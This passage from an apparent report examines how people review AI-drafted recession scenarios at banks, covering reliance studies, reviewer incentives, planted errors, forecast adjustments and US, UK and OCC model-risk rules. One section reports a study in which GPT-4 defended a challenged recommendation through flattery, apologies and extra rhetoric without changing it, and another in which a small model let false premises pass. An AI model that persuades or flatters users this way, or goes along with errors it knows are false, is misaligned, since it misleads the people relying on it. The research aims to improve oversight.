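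Results from other studies are mostly closer to those from the puzzles. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI even when it was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised reliance somewhat but left accuracy about the same, however persuasive they were. There is preliminary evidence that the most persuasive versions made decisions worse. Asking a model for a longer and more convincing rationale may therefore not help an organisation's reviewers find more mistakes.

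### What happens when a reviewer argues with the model

A reviewer who doubts a figure can ask the model to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and sorted the replies by the kind of persuasion in them.

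When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4's replies defended it in three escalating stages:

1. They added statistics and other information in support of the original conclusion.
2. If the consultant pressed further, they apologised, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, while keeping the conclusion.
3. If the doubts continued, they drew on a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and the working relationship.

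The model produced the extra material to argue for an answer it had already given, but a consultant might have taken it for a fresh analysis. The apologies can also mislead a reviewer, who may stop at "you are correct" and not notice that the recommendation hasn't changed.

Accounts differ on the number of consultants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244. Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate the model's output, so the larger figure may include consultants who never challenged it.

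Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. The designers of the case treated one answer as correct, but the objection is fair for scenarios, where a model that defends the recession in its scenario may be no more wrong than the reviewer who disputes it. The study is also better evidence about the model's replies than about their effect on people, since Walsh doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of them.

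A newer model may do the opposite and go along with a false statement. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, on 300 false statements, presenting each one alone and then inside an ordinary work request. In 134 cases (45%), the model corrected the statement when it stood alone but let it pass when it was part of a request.

This could easily happen when an analyst edits a scenario. Suppose the analyst writes, "Inflation is already below 1%, so redo the recession with interest rates at zero," when inflation is actually 3%. The model may rewrite the scenario without mentioning the mistake. The result for one small model doesn't show how often the strongest models would do this, and larger models may well be better at pointing out such mistakes.

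When a reviewer challenges a figure, the model may defend it with mere rhetoric or change it just to comply, so either response calls for caution. A reviewer who says "surely 30% is too much" also reveals which answer they would prefer. Asking for an estimate in a new conversation, with the same facts but without the disputed figure, is more informative. Repeating this several times shows whether the original figure was typical, though even close agreement wouldn't show that it is right.

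### Why rare errors are expensive to find

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to check an AI system's work costs more as its errors become rarer (their research is summarised by Knowledge at Wharton). Reviewers have to put effort into checking output that is almost always right, and their employer can't easily see whether they did.

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose that checking a draft costs a reviewer £10 worth of effort, and that the bank pays only when the reviewer catches an error. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate times the reward is at least £10. The smallest reward that works is therefore:

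reward = £10 / error rate

- At an error rate of 5%, the reward must be £200.
- At an error rate of 0.5%, it must be £2,000.

These figures assume that a reviewer who checks a draft always finds the error. If the reviewer finds only half of the errors, both rewards double.

The larger reward keeps the average payment at £10 per draft but makes the reviewer's earnings much riskier. Someone who checks 40 drafts puts in effort worth £400. The chance of finding no errors, and so earning nothing, is 0.95⁴⁰ = 13% at the higher error rate and 0.995⁴⁰ = 82% at the lower one. At the lower rate, most people would either want extra pay, which would raise the cost of review, or only skim the drafts.

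The organisation may also decide that checking isn't worth the cost. If an undetected error costs the bank £1,500 on average, leaving a draft unchecked costs 0.005 × £1,500 = £7.50, less than the £10 of effort. Bastani and Cachon point out that leaders may then sensibly let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. For a scenario behind £2 billion of lending, an error would cost so much more that the bank should still pay for checking.

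Paying reviewers per error would work badly for scenarios because someone has to decide what counts as an error. A wrong subtraction clearly does, but software finds those at almost no cost. Whether a 25% fall in office values is too mild is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who earned £200 per objection could object to every recession scenario. The bank would do better to pay for reviewers' time and ask them to record what they checked. The threat of legal liability won't be enough on its own either, because most hypothetical recessions never happen, so nobody discovers what was wrong with them.

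Incentives can even make people avoid information. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School. Participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans, with an AI system's risk assessments. They could ask why the system rated one applicant as riskier than another, and the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to see the explanation, and they were more likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

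The head of property lending in the earlier bank example would similarly gain from not asking where a mild fall in office values came from. Giving every committee member access to the prompt and sources won't help much if the members who would learn the most from reading them also stand to lose the most by it. Someone without a stake should have the job of reading them and reporting what they contain.

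Trust in the system also plays a part. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) reports on a Microsoft survey in which workers who had more confidence in generative AI said they relied less on critical thinking. One said they used AI to save time and "don't have much room to ponder over the result". The survey can't show that confidence made workers think less critically, and in some cases the confidence may have been justified. But the comment describes a common problem. If a manager has already allocated the hours that AI will save, the reviewer can't use them to check its output.

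One response is to direct reviewers to the drafts most likely to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in their puzzle study if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top option was clearly ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. The combination would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI and 60.5% for the people who saw its probabilities. They did this afterwards using existing answers, so the method needs a proper test. Scenarios don't come with such probabilities, but a bank could use the spread between repeated runs as a rough substitute and send the least stable figures to its most experienced reviewer, although a figure can be stable and wrong.

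### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Several of the MIT Solve reviewers suggested forming an opinion before seeing the recommendation. Lane and colleagues found the idea promising but didn't test it, and noted that it would take reviewers more time and effort.

The 27 participants in Cohen and colleagues' first study solved a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

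| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and they would probably have done better by copying it, but many kept their own wrong answers. Each extra point of initial confidence went with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with theirs. An early judgement therefore makes people less likely to adopt the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, the study can't show how the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

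The explanation at the end raised confidence but not accuracy. An organisation that asks its reviewers how confident they feel could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the explanations improve accuracy.

An experiment at the clothing company H&M compared different orders of using AI and working alone, but it measured employees' sense of ownership rather than whether they caught errors. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* (2026) reports that Moran Lazar and colleagues asked 403 employees for ideas on using shop space more sustainably. Some used GPT-4o throughout, some started with it and finished alone, and some started alone and then used it. Time spent working alone increased people's sense that the idea was theirs, especially when they had produced the first idea themselves. People who felt more ownership were also more willing to promote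 the idea.

Managers who wrote the first outline of a scenario may be more willing to act on the result, but they may also be less critical of it, a risk already raised at the Borås workshop.

In scenario review, it still seems worth having members make their own estimates before they see the model's, even if this doesn't make anyone more accurate. As with a committee's weights, these estimates show how far the draft is from what members expected, and the chair can't recover that information once members have seen the model's figure.

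### Warnings and lists of evidence

Adding a warning to the screen is much easier than changing a procedure, but it seems to do little. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer about relying on the model and a version of the answer with the uncertain parts highlighted. In one task, people estimated numbers, and the researchers made the model's advice poor as often as it was good. People mostly adopted the advice whether or not they saw the disclaimer or the highlighting, and their estimates were no more accurate with advice than without it.

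That task is more like a committee's work on the size of a shock than a multiple-choice puzzle is. But it had true values, so the researchers could tell which advice was poor. A note at the top of a scenario saying "AI-generated, please check" is therefore unlikely to be enough, and it makes the organisation wrongly believe it has dealt with the problem.

Another approach is for the AI to list evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Results are mixed. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who judged houses this way used the evidence more often than people who received a recommendation, but in some cases it led many of them to a wrong decision. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement over other kinds of AI support or no AI, and people took longer than those who received only a recommendation.

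The format may still suit scenarios better than it suited these tasks. A committee deciding how far office values should fall in a scenario needs arguments on both sides more than a verdict. But whoever reads the list has to check that the evidence is real and relevant, because a model can argue both sides equally fluently, and a weak case will look as strong as a good one if each has five points.

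### Planted errors and checks outside the chat

Planting errors in a few drafts directly addresses the vigilance problem. Suppose that 0.5% of a bank's drafts contain a real error and the bank plants errors in another 5%. A reviewer who checks 40 drafts has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one error, up from 18% without the planted ones. In the reward example, the payment needed for each catch falls from £2,000 to about £180.

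Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors and finds three real ones, the best guess is that there were 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors and that two remain. This estimate is very rough, because catching six of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real errors at from about three to twelve.

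The exercise also relies on real errors being as easy to spot as planted ones, which is a weak assumption for scenarios. A bank can plant a wrong baseline, a source that doesn't support its figure, or a central bank that raises rates for no stated reason, but it can't easily plant a scenario that is too mild, because people would disagree about whether that was an error. The exercise therefore measures whether reviewers notice faults that someone could define in advance. A reviewer who catches all of them may still fail to ask why every recession in the set has falling interest rates.

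There is little evidence that planting errors works in scenario review, because the test with falsified estimates described earlier involved only one cybersecurity expert. A bank that tries it should have someone other than the reviewer keep a list of the planted errors and correct them before the drafts reach the committee.

According to Walsh, Randazzo and colleagues mainly advise checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest asking the model for neutral, academic replies and having other AI systems criticise its output, though those systems can share the first model's mistakes. The study observed consultants checking inside the conversation and had no group that checked elsewhere, so it did not test whether outside checks work better. The advice is still sensible, because a lease contract or a historical price index stays the same however the reviewer words the question.

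No outside source can confirm a whole scenario. The analyst can check the baseline, past property crashes and the leases, but nobody can look up a claim such as "two regional lenders fail together". The analyst should mark such claims as judgements and put a person's name beside each, so that the committee knows whom to question.

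## Do human changes make the result better?

A reviewer can correct a model's mistake or make a sound figure worse, and the minutes may not show which happened. In the earlier bank example, the analyst raised the assumed fall in office values from 10% to 30%, and the committee settled on 25%. Both had reasons for their changes, but nobody can check which of the three figures was best.

None of the studies measured whether people's edits improved an AI-generated scenario, although one compared scenario workshops with and without AI. Most of the evidence therefore comes from forecasts and other tasks with known answers.

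### Managers who adjusted sales forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. At each company, software forecast product demand and managers could change the forecasts. The researchers collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on review meetings. At the food company, managers changed 91% of the software's forecasts.

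Leaving out the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. This is a modest improvement for a lot of work, and the effect varied greatly between kinds of change. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast helped much more than raising it. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. For example, the software forecasts sales of 600, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. If the managers had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

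*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a later paper on the four companies, likewise reports that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them, but that small adjustments often reduced it.

Fildes and Goodwin think large changes do better than small ones because making them takes courage. A manager who doubles a forecast will have to explain it if sales disappoint, so probably has solid information. A manager may make a small change only to show that they are doing their job. If this is right, telling managers to make bigger changes wouldn't help, because the information behind a change matters more than its size. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor record of upward changes on optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

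In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin return to the drug company, covering fifteen years of its forecasting and analysing more than 3,000 forecasts. Managers changed 62% of the forecasts, supposedly to reflect news about the market. Only 51.3% of the changed forecasts became more accurate, but the median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3% because the helpful changes reduced error by more than the harmful ones increased it.

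The direction of the change mattered here too. Downward changes improved the forecast 59% of the time, compared with 46% for upward ones. Downward changes of between 10% and 50% reduced the error by about a quarter, while upward changes of that size increased it by about 3%. But in nine cases managers cut the forecast to zero and the product sold anyway.

The finding about small changes is probably the easiest to apply to scenarios. When Soleimani ran the same prompts twice, growth shocks differed by up to 1.3 percentage points, so a committee debating whether to move growth from −2.2% to −2.3% is considering a smaller change than rerunning the model might produce. The finding about direction is harder to apply. The equivalent of an optimistic sales forecast would be a milder recession, which some members may want for their own reasons, but nobody has tested whether edits that make scenarios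 milder do worse than edits that make them more severe.

### The retailer with the terrible forecasts

The retailer's managers seemed to be making their forecasts worse. Their upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction.

Fildes and Goodwin found that the managers were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, while the software forecast the most likely demand. If the software forecast 500 units, a manager might enter 550 to avoid running out. The higher figure could be a sensible stock level even if the company sold 500. But the managers still called it a forecast, so colleagues could easily take it for expected sales, and nobody had worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for.

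The same confusion can ruin a scenario. Suppose a model drafts a severe recession for a bank's stress test, with a 30% fall in office values, and a reviewer who expects a 5% fall next year changes the figure to 10%. The new figure is probably a better forecast, but it makes a worse stress test because the bank wanted to know whether it could survive a severe recession. Before people edit a number, they should agree whether it represents the expected outcome, a bad outcome or the worst outcome the bank wants to withstand. The baseline needs the expected outcome, and the shock usually needs one of the other two.

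### What a person adds to an AI system

The forecasting software in these companies was fairly simple. For AI, the best-known summary is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision, much as a scenario reviewer does.

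People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). So on average, an organisation would have got a better result by using only the better of the two. Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

The average depends heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns across two tasks with the same design.

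| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, whereas people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, can't tell when the AI has misjudged one.

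Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but studies of generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code such studies, and its October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

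People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this as something to test in further experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The finding fits the approach at Fazer and Unum, where people worked out the logic of the scenarios and a model wrote the narratives.

To apply these results to scenarios, an organisation would have to know whether its reviewers or its model would do better alone. It could find this out in an afternoon for bird photographs, but nobody has a score for either on recessions, so even a confident committee can't tell which of the table's first two rows applies to it.

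### Thirty ventures and a contest

Language models beat people in a recent contest that comes closer to strategic judgement. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and asked people and language models to predict which would raise the most. The contestants made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still going on, so the results could not have been in any model's training data.

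About twenty models compared each of the 30 projects with every other in both orders, which takes 870 comparisons. A group of 346 people with management experience split the same comparisons among themselves, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital ranked all the projects on camera, without AI or search engines. All of them read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

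In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no better than chance.

| Contestant | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than the model's ranking alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check on a stronger model brings noise back into the result.

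The contest is a fair test of judgement from a written summary, and newer models may well do even better, but thirty projects is a small sample. The gap of 0.29 between the best model and the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The investors also had to judge from summaries written by GPT-5, and couldn't use outside knowledge or question suppliers and founders. The researchers combined finished rankings by formula, so nobody saw the model's ranking and decided what to change.

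The result also depends on how the rankings are scored. The managers' overall ranking was close to random, yet their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with only 50% for the best investor's top five. A few projects raised most of the money, so identifying those mattered more than ordering the rest. The same is probably true of scenario review, where recognising the one scenario that could cause a bank to fail is more useful than ranking twenty mild recessions correctly.

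### Why a second opinion can make an estimate worse

Whether averaging two opinions improves the result depends on how accurate each one is and whether they tend to err in the same way.

Suppose a model's forecasts of office values are typically off by 1 percentage point and a lending manager's by 2, and neither leans consistently high or low. If *m* and *h* are the two typical errors and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the weight the manager's forecast should get is:

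w = (m² − ρmh) / (m² + h² − 2ρmh)

With unrelated errors, this gives 1 / 5 = 20%. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives (1 − 1) / 3 = 0.

| Typical error of the result | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple average of the two | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Best possible mix | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A simple average of the manager's and the model's forecasts is worse than the model alone in both columns. In the first column, the manager's forecasts can improve the result, but only with a weight of about a fifth. In the second, including them does not improve the result, even though they are useful on their own.

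The second column may be nearer the truth. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. They also worked out when someone who doesn't know how good an AI system is can be sure of gaining from its advice. If the errors overlap, the AI has to be good enough, and the person's own estimate poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

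People seem to give their own opinion a fairly large weight. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They gave advice from an "enterprise AI" a weight of 65% and advice from a human expert 55%, which left 35% and 45% for their first forecast. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones. But in the example above, a 35% weight on one's own opinion would be too much.

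### AI in a scenario workshop

Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared scenario planning with and without AI in three Taiwanese companies. In one workshop, ten managers worked with whiteboards and sticky notes. In the other two, 22 managers used a tool built on Google's Gemini that structured the brainstorming and drafted the narratives. Each workshop lasted four hours.

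| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| "An efficient use of our time" (out of 5) | 3.40 | 4.41 |
| Satisfaction with the insights (out of 5) | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Outside forces identified | 14 | 25.5 |
| Strategic options | 7 | 12.5 |
| Finished scenarios | 3 | 3 |

The managers clearly liked the AI version more, but we can't tell from the study whether they produced better scenarios. Wu measured the quality of their decisions with a questionnaire right after the workshop, so "quality" means what the managers thought of their own work. Nobody outside the workshops judged the scenarios or checked later whether the strategies had worked. Although people can be pleased with a bad scenario, perceived quality still has some value because managers are more likely to use a scenario they respect.

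The counts are even weaker evidence. They compare one workshop with two, and neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The companies also differed, so the group without AI may simply have had fewer ideas. The counts also don't show whether the eleven extra forces (twenty-five rather than fourteen) were useful.

### Should people change less?

The contest and the two meta-analyses make a good case for limiting human changes to a model's output. If a model is already better than people at a task, each change has to improve on a strong result. People often can't tell which of their changes will do so, and the ones that don't still take up meeting time. This argument is convincing for judgements that people make repeatedly from the same written information, where someone records how accurate they were.

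The argument is much less convincing for the size of a hypothetical shock. It assumes that an unedited figure is the model's best judgement, but in Soleimani's experiment the growth figure came mainly from the range in the prompt. A committee that leaves such a figure alone is mostly deferring to whoever wrote the prompt, who may know less about office values than the committee does.

Models also have faults that an informed person could correct. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models project recent trends in individual shares' returns forward, although those returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. A consistent bias is easier to correct than random error, because the same adjustment helps every time. But people extrapolate in a similar way, so a reviewer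 who relies on intuition about the trend may make the same mistake. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested four AI systems and found recurring financial misconceptions and a reliance on outdated information. A reviewer with current figures can correct the outdated information without any special forecasting skill.

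### What people can bring

The best reason to change a model's draft is to add knowledge the model lacks. The sales forecasts support this indirectly, since the changes that helped most were ones managers were unlikely to make without good information. But people easily treat something as new knowledge when it isn't. The drug company held review meetings to add news about the market, but in one of them managers mostly looked for explanations of the last three months' sales figures, which the software already had. It is therefore useful to ask reviewers what they know that wasn't in the prompt. If a reviewer knows, for example, that most office tenants have eight years left on their leases, the analyst can add this to the prompt and run all the scenarios again, which is better than correcting one of them by hand.

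**Responsibility** is a separate reason to let people edit a scenario. A committee has to defend its scenario, and members may not want to defend a figure they had no power to change. That is a good argument for letting them change it, but their changes won't necessarily make it more accurate. People who edit a figure also may not see the result as their own. At the drug company, managers had reworked most of the forecasts and still called them "System forecasts".

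People may also **learn** by making changes, and those who will have to act in a crisis arguably need the practice. The results here depend on whether people find out how they did. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. In those 10, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in the rest they did worse (−0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

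These comparisons are between different studies, and no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The estimates with feedback are also too imprecise to rule out zero. Still, the explanation makes sense, because people who never see the outcome can't learn when to trust the AI or themselves. People who work on scenarios usually don't see the outcome, so a committee can edit recession scenarios for ten years and become more confident without getting any better at it.

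### Keeping score

The drug company's managers couldn't have learned much from their changes, because they hadn't kept the software's original forecasts. They had still believed for years that making the changes was valuable. Fildes and Goodwin had to recreate the forecasts with a similar program. They estimated that the first round of changes, made before the review meetings, had barely altered the median error (14.5%, compared with 14.8% for the recreated forecasts).

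An organisation that wants to avoid this has to save the figure at every stage. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps four versions: a simple baseline, the machine's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the published one. The score for a change is called forecast value added:

value added = error before the change − error after it

A positive score means the change helped. A bank can use the score on parts of its scenario work that can later be checked, such as the baseline after a year, or an overlay on next year's expected loan losses once the losses are known. Here are three invented examples.

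| What people changed | Model's figure | After the change | Outcome | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points |
| Empty office space | 14% | 18% | 17% | 3 − 1 = +2 points |
| Card losses, with an overlay | £40m | £46m | £43m | 3 − 3 = £0m |

The overlay in the last row went in the right direction but too far, so the bank would have done just as well without it. Someone who recorded only that losses were higher than the model's forecast would have counted the overlay as a success.

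The reason for each change belongs next to the score. Fildes and Goodwin report a survey in which 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies the two researchers visited did so effectively. A short list of categories is enough to start with, such as new data, a faulty mechanism, local knowledge, or a compromise between members. After a few years the bank might find that changes based on local knowledge usually help and compromises don't. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent revise forecasts only through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence, and people could follow the same rule.

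Scores for individual reviewers need more care. *Phorecaster365* points out that a manager may give the hardest cases to the best reviewer, who then has the worst record. Comparing each figure before and after a change removes only part of this problem, because some figures are harder to improve than others.

The bank will also have few changes to score. Suppose that 59% of a committee's changes help, as with the downward changes at the drug company. The bank would need about 240 scored changes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from chance. A committee that makes twenty checkable changes a year would take twelve years to reach that number. The bank could shorten this by pooling the records of several committees, or by measuring how much each change helped as well as whether it did.

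For the parts that can never be checked, the bank can ask experts who took no part to compare the draft with the edited version, without telling them which is which. Their judgements are still opinions, but they aren't grading their own work. The bank can also run both versions through its loss model to see whether the change affected the decision. In the earlier example, capital in the worst scenario was below the bank's floor with or without the overlay, so the committee would have had to reconsider the lending either way.

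## What do regulators and the law require of reviewers?

The main rules on models and AI were not written for AI-generated scenarios, so an organisation has to work out which apply. Banks face the most detailed expectations. For other companies, the main requirements are directors' general duties and, if they operate in Europe, the EU's AI Act.

### The American guidance

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulate American banks, issued joint guidance on 17 April 2026 on how banks should manage their models. The guidance, known as SR 26-2 after the number of the Fed's letter, replaced SR 11-7, the standard since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

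The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge as part of good practice. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, which closely match the competence, incentives and influence named in SR 11-7. In a change of emphasis, the agencies now tie the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the structure of the risk department. A bank can't defend a weak validation by pointing to its organisation chart, but it may also feel freer to let validators work closely with the people whose work they check.

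The agencies also state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. According to a footnote, however, supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. If a bank never validated its loss model, an examiner couldn't criticise it for departing from SR 26-2 but could still argue that lending billions based on an unchecked model was unsafe.

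Banks may treat the guidance as binding anyway. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though it was labelled guidance.

### Two recessions, one of them outside the guidance

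SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. If the bank in the earlier example were a large American bank, its scenario work would divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the work | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
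|---|---|---|
| Recession path from a statistical model | Yes | It turns data into estimates using economic theory |
| Recession path drafted by a language model | No | The agencies exclude generative AI |
| Screening rules that reject impossible values | No | They are fixed rules with no theory behind them |
| Subtracting the baseline in a spreadsheet | No | It is simple arithmetic |
| Loss model that uses either path | Yes | It turns the path into estimated losses |

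The first two rows could contain the same figures for growth, unemployment and interest rates, but the guidance covers only the first. The bank would have good reason to check the second path more carefully, since a language model may not produce it again. SR 11-7 might have covered the second too, because its definition included methods with qualitative inputs as long as the output was a number.

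The agencies leave controls on the language model's path to the bank's own risk management and governance. The path may still be reviewed once the bank feeds it into a loss model. Good testing of a loss model includes checking the quality and relevance of its inputs, and the agencies ask banks to consider assumptions that several models share. If the bank runs one AI-generated recession through its models for mortgages, credit cards and office loans, an error in that recession distorts all three results. A validator of any of these models would therefore have grounds to ask where the recession came from, although the guidance doesn't discuss this case.

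In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC had listed no such request among its bulletins by 13 November (OCC, 2026). The FDIC published a separate request for information, but it concerned examinations of banks' information technology (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

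The exclusion may matter less in an examination than on paper. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said supervisors were using existing frameworks, including the one for model risk, to assess banks' AI. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), supervisors were also asking whether people remained involved in key decisions. Those questions mostly concerned AI agents that act by themselves, so they don't show how an examiner would treat a scenario.

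### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework that its examiners can use to assess generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) calls these systems "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework adds no requirements for banks, but they can use it to anticipate what an examiner might ask.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) sets out two kinds of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person watches a system that is already running and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Scenario review is almost always the first kind, because a scenario has no effect until someone bases a decision on it.

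According to National Law Review's summary of the framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and the capacity to do the job, and clicking a button to approve may not count as meaningful oversight. Including capacity is useful because an analyst with two hours to review thirty-four drafts has three and a half minutes for each, too little to check a single source, however expert and independent the analyst is.

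How much review a scenario needs depends on how the bank classifies it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners can use to place an AI system in one of four risk tiers:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
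- how well people can explain the output
- its provenance

A scenario used to support £2 billion of office lending would score low on autonomy, because the model can't make loans, but high on consequences. The bank also can't easily take back a loan. Explanation is another weak point, because the figures in Soleimani's experiment followed the stories only loosely.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the OCC as suggesting that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes relevant to decisions. A bank may therefore be wrong to classify the whole scenario exercise as low-risk, even though the OCC's own example of a safer use is a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A scenario becomes relevant to decisions when the committee stops treating it as one of several ideas and uses it to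 set a lending limit, so it would be sensible to require the full review at that point.

The framework is a small example of the problem. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but readers can't tell from this who that person was, how long the review took or what changed.

### Britain, the euro area and Singapore

British rules probably cover a recession scenario drafted by a language model. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Their definition of a model includes methods whose inputs or outputs are qualitative, so it could cover the scenario's narrative as well as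 its numbers.

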